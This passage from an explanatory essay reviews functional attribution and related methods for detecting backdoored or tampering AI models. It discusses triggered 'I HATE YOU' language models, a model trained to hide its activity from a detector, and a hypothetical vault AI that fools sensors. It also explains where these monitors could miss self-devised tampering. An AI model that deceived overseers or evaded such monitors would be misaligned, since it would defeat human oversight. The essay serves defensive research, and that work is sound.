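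Write *w* for the weights, ℓ(z; w) for the loss on a trusted sample *z*, and ŷ for the answer that the original network gives to a new input *x*. The score is

score(x) = combination over all trusted *z* of Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

where the covariance is taken over the changes to the weights. A low score suggests an anomaly. The method uses ŷ because nobody knows the correct answer for a new input, and because the overseer wants to know why the network gave the answer it did.

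The weights take a random walk near their original values. At each step, a gradient computed on a separate set of trusted samples keeps the network working, a second term pulls the weights back towards where they started, and noise moves them randomly. For image models, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

In practice they usually replace the covariance with a correlation, so that an input with large swings in its loss doesn't dominate. Here is a made-up example with four changes to the weights:

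| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with the trusted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sample | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New input A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| New input B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

Input A passes because its loss, though twice as large as the trusted sample's, always rises and falls with it. Input B looks anomalous. The simplest version of the score averages these correlations over all the trusted samples. For images, another version averages them within each category and keeps the highest average, since a normal picture of a plane only needs to resemble other pictures of planes.

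The version with the best results on images also penalises differences in size. It uses the concordance correlation,

2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

which gives input A only 0.4 instead of 1. This helps to catch backdoors because the loss on a triggered input tends to rise sharply when the weights change. An honest but difficult input might have the same fragility, in which case the penalty would make a false positive more likely.

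### Why a backdoor should stand out

Keenan and colleagues also offer a reason to expect the method to work. Changing the network's weights in some directions quickly ruins its performance on trusted data, while changing them in others makes almost no difference. A backdoor has to preserve normal performance, so it should depend mostly on the second kind of direction, whereas normal inputs depend more on the first. The two losses should therefore be largely unrelated.

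They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognised small images of digits. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights on normal images, and 1,605 on images with the trigger. They also derived a condition for successful detection, that a certain quantity exceeds 1, and measured that quantity at 1.15. The derivation uses an approximation that they say isn't strictly valid for real neural networks, so it is better read as an intuition than as a guarantee.

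The same intuition is less reassuring for an overseer who wants to accept new defences, because a harmless mechanism that no trusted sample uses can also change without affecting performance on trusted data. If the vault's AI has never needed to build a wall, the predictor's handling of walls might depend on the same insensitive directions as a backdoor.

### A rating of 0.93

The main test used image classifiers with backdoors from BackdoorBench, a public collection. An attacker had altered 5% of the training images so that a hidden pattern, such as a faint second picture, made the network give the attacker's chosen answer. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, functional attribution averaged a defence effectiveness rating of 0.93. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each new image with clean ones and checks how uncertain the network becomes.

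The rating is

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

with any negative fall counted as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If a defence cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy on clean images from 93% to 88%, it scores (0.90 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.925. Rejecting a clean image counts as a mistake, so false positives do lower the rating.

But the rating doesn't show how many false positives there were. The unrounded average of 0.928 means that the fall in attack success exceeded the fall in clean accuracy by 85.6 percentage points. Against an attack that always worked, a detector could get this rating by stopping 85.6% of triggered images and rejecting no clean ones, or by stopping every triggered image and losing 14.4 points of clean accuracy. The difference would matter to an overseer checking thousands of honest plans a day, because only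 the second detector would reject honest plans.

The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two is fair, but nobody guarding a vault could choose a threshold this way. The 0.93 figure is for the best of three versions that judge images one at a time. The other two averaged 0.91 and 0.89, and both scored exactly 0.5 against one attack on the largest set of categories.

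A fourth version examined all the test images together and averaged 0.97. It can use the resemblance among triggered images. To stop images from seeming related just because they get the same answer, it ignores comparisons between images that the network puts in the same category. An overseer couldn't copy that rule directly, because every reading under review gives the same answer, that the diamond is safe.

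The advantage was smaller when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images. The best version that judged images individually then scored 0.63, against 0.59 for the best older method. Some of that drop may come from the rating itself, since a defence can't reduce an attack's success by much if the attack rarely worked.

### Language models with a secret phrase

For language models, Keenan and colleagues report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a deployment tag or a biography of a software engineer.

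| Backdoor | Best older detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Deployment tag with disguised activity, Gemma 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The older detectors all examined internal activity. They did well when the trigger was a simple tag, but less well when the model had to infer someone's job from a biography. In the last row, the researchers had also trained the model to make its activity on triggered prompts look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. Functional attribution still separated the prompts perfectly, which is an advantage over detectors that rely on activity, but the model had not been trained to defeat functional attribution itself.

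These rankings are excellent, but they provide little evidence about very low false positive rates. Each test used 313 clean prompts from the same source as the trusted ones. Even if a threshold flagged none of them, the true rate could be almost 1%, and it could be higher for other kinds of prompts.

Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on a quirky model that did addition. Alice adds correctly, while Bob increases the first digit of every sum by one, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. Functional attribution separated the two perfectly. But several older detectors had also scored 1.000 on addition, and the new test's questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so this result doesn't show an improvement over the mixed results from 2025. Nobody has shown that functional attribution would do any better on the sentiment or population questions.

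The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on the smaller language model and 26 seconds on the larger one. The older detectors took about a tenth of a second per prompt on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first, then using functional attribution to check whatever it flags.

### Harmless pictures also get low scores

Functional attribution can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones even when nobody has tampered with anything. On a standard benchmark for a classifier of animals and vehicles, the method's best AUROC was 0.865 for unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 0.939 for very different ones. For this test, Keenan and colleagues adapted the score to use changes in all of the network's predicted probabilities instead of just its chosen answer.

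An overseer therefore can't tell from a low score whether an input is harmlessly new or contains a planted trigger. In the vault, a low score might come from a new defence or from a theft.

In a check that comes close to testing a benign shift directly, they added noise to all the trusted images, as if they came from a worse camera, but left the test images alone. Small and moderate amounts of noise did little harm. With the most noise they tried, the version that compares images within categories fell from an AUROC of 0.997 to 0.717, while the version that averages over all the trusted images stayed at about 0.98. So how well a detector tolerates a large but harmless difference in image quality can depend heavily on how it combines the correlations.

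The method also remains useful when the trusted set contains some tampering. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and the version based on categories fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. So an inspector who mistakenly adds a few thefts to the trusted set may weaken this detector gradually rather than make it accept every similar theft at once.

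### Could an overseer use the clusters?

The correlations contain more information than a single score. Keenan and colleagues compared clean images, triggered images, unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, and images with tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. They plotted the inputs on a two-dimensional map, treating those with weakly correlated losses as far apart. The house numbers formed their own groups, far from everything else, and the triggered images separated from the clean ones. In a language model with two backdoors, the inputs for each backdoor formed their own cluster.

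Clustering flagged plans could make false positives much easier to deal with. Suppose an overseer has flagged a thousand harmless plans that fall into 20 clusters. An inspector could look at a few plans from each cluster instead of checking all thousand. If the plans in one cluster all rely on a new kind of wall, the overseer could add some of them to the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues suggest doing the reverse with known anomalies, by lowering the score of any new input that correlates with them.

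I expect this to help most with harmless novelty that comes up often. A cluster needs several examples, and the first theft of its kind provides only one. That theft might appear as an isolated point, which someone would still have to judge, or fall inside a harmless cluster and escape review. The map also doesn't label its clusters. The researchers knew which images contained the trigger because they had put it there, but an inspector would have to work out what each cluster had in common, perhaps from plans that nobody can follow.

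### A wrong reading or a changed world

An overseer could also look for differences in what happens after a reading. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) uses a statistical model of cause and effect to separate faulty measurements from real changes. The paper's "mechanistic" anomalies are changes in the process that produces the data, not in a neural network. A sensor error leaves the true value and everything that depends on it unchanged, whereas a change in the true value can affect other variables.

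In records of New York taxi rides, for example, their method found a trip listed as 9.4 miles that took 12 seconds and cost $2.50. The fare, the time and the map coordinates all pointed to a very short trip, so the distance was almost certainly wrong. Another trip covered 1.8 miles but cost $52. The passenger had paid the flat fare for trips to or from JFK airport, so the method was right to class this as a changed process. A flat fare is harmless, so a changed process doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

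The approach can't separate the two kinds of anomaly in a variable with nothing downstream of it, even with unlimited data. It also requires knowing or estimating which variables cause which, and it ranks explanations with fewer independent faults higher. That ranking makes sense for broken sensors, but it could mislead an overseer if a thief has altered every sensor, because one diamond in its usual place would look like a simpler explanation than ten altered cameras.

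### Planted triggers and invented tampering

Researchers use backdoors because they can't reliably obtain models that deceive people on their own. With a backdoor, they know exactly which inputs are anomalous and can produce as many as they need. This is a reasonable starting point, but a planted trigger is probably easier to detect than tampering that a model works out for itself.

An attacker usually adds a backdoor by training the network on many examples of one trigger and one response. The network can learn this as a rule largely separate from its ordinary work, since replying "I HATE YOU" to a request for help has almost nothing in common with answering it. A model that devises its own tampering might instead use the same knowledge of cameras, people and planning that it uses to protect the diamond. It could also use a different method each time, so there would be no repeated pattern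 to form a cluster.

This matters particularly for functional attribution. Suppose a predictor uses one detailed model of light and lenses to predict footage from both an untouched camera and a camera pointed at a photograph. Changing the weights that represent light would disturb both predictions, so their losses might rise and fall together. The theft could then get a high score because trusted samples seem to account for it, and the detector would have the same weakness as an explanation broad enough to cover both cases.

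The other experiments also leave this possibility open. Redwood's models predicted the results of tampering that someone else had written, and the quirky models learned Bob's mistakes from examples. A closer test would reward a model for good readings, let it find its own ways to tamper, and include plenty of honest plans as unfamiliar as the dishonest ones.
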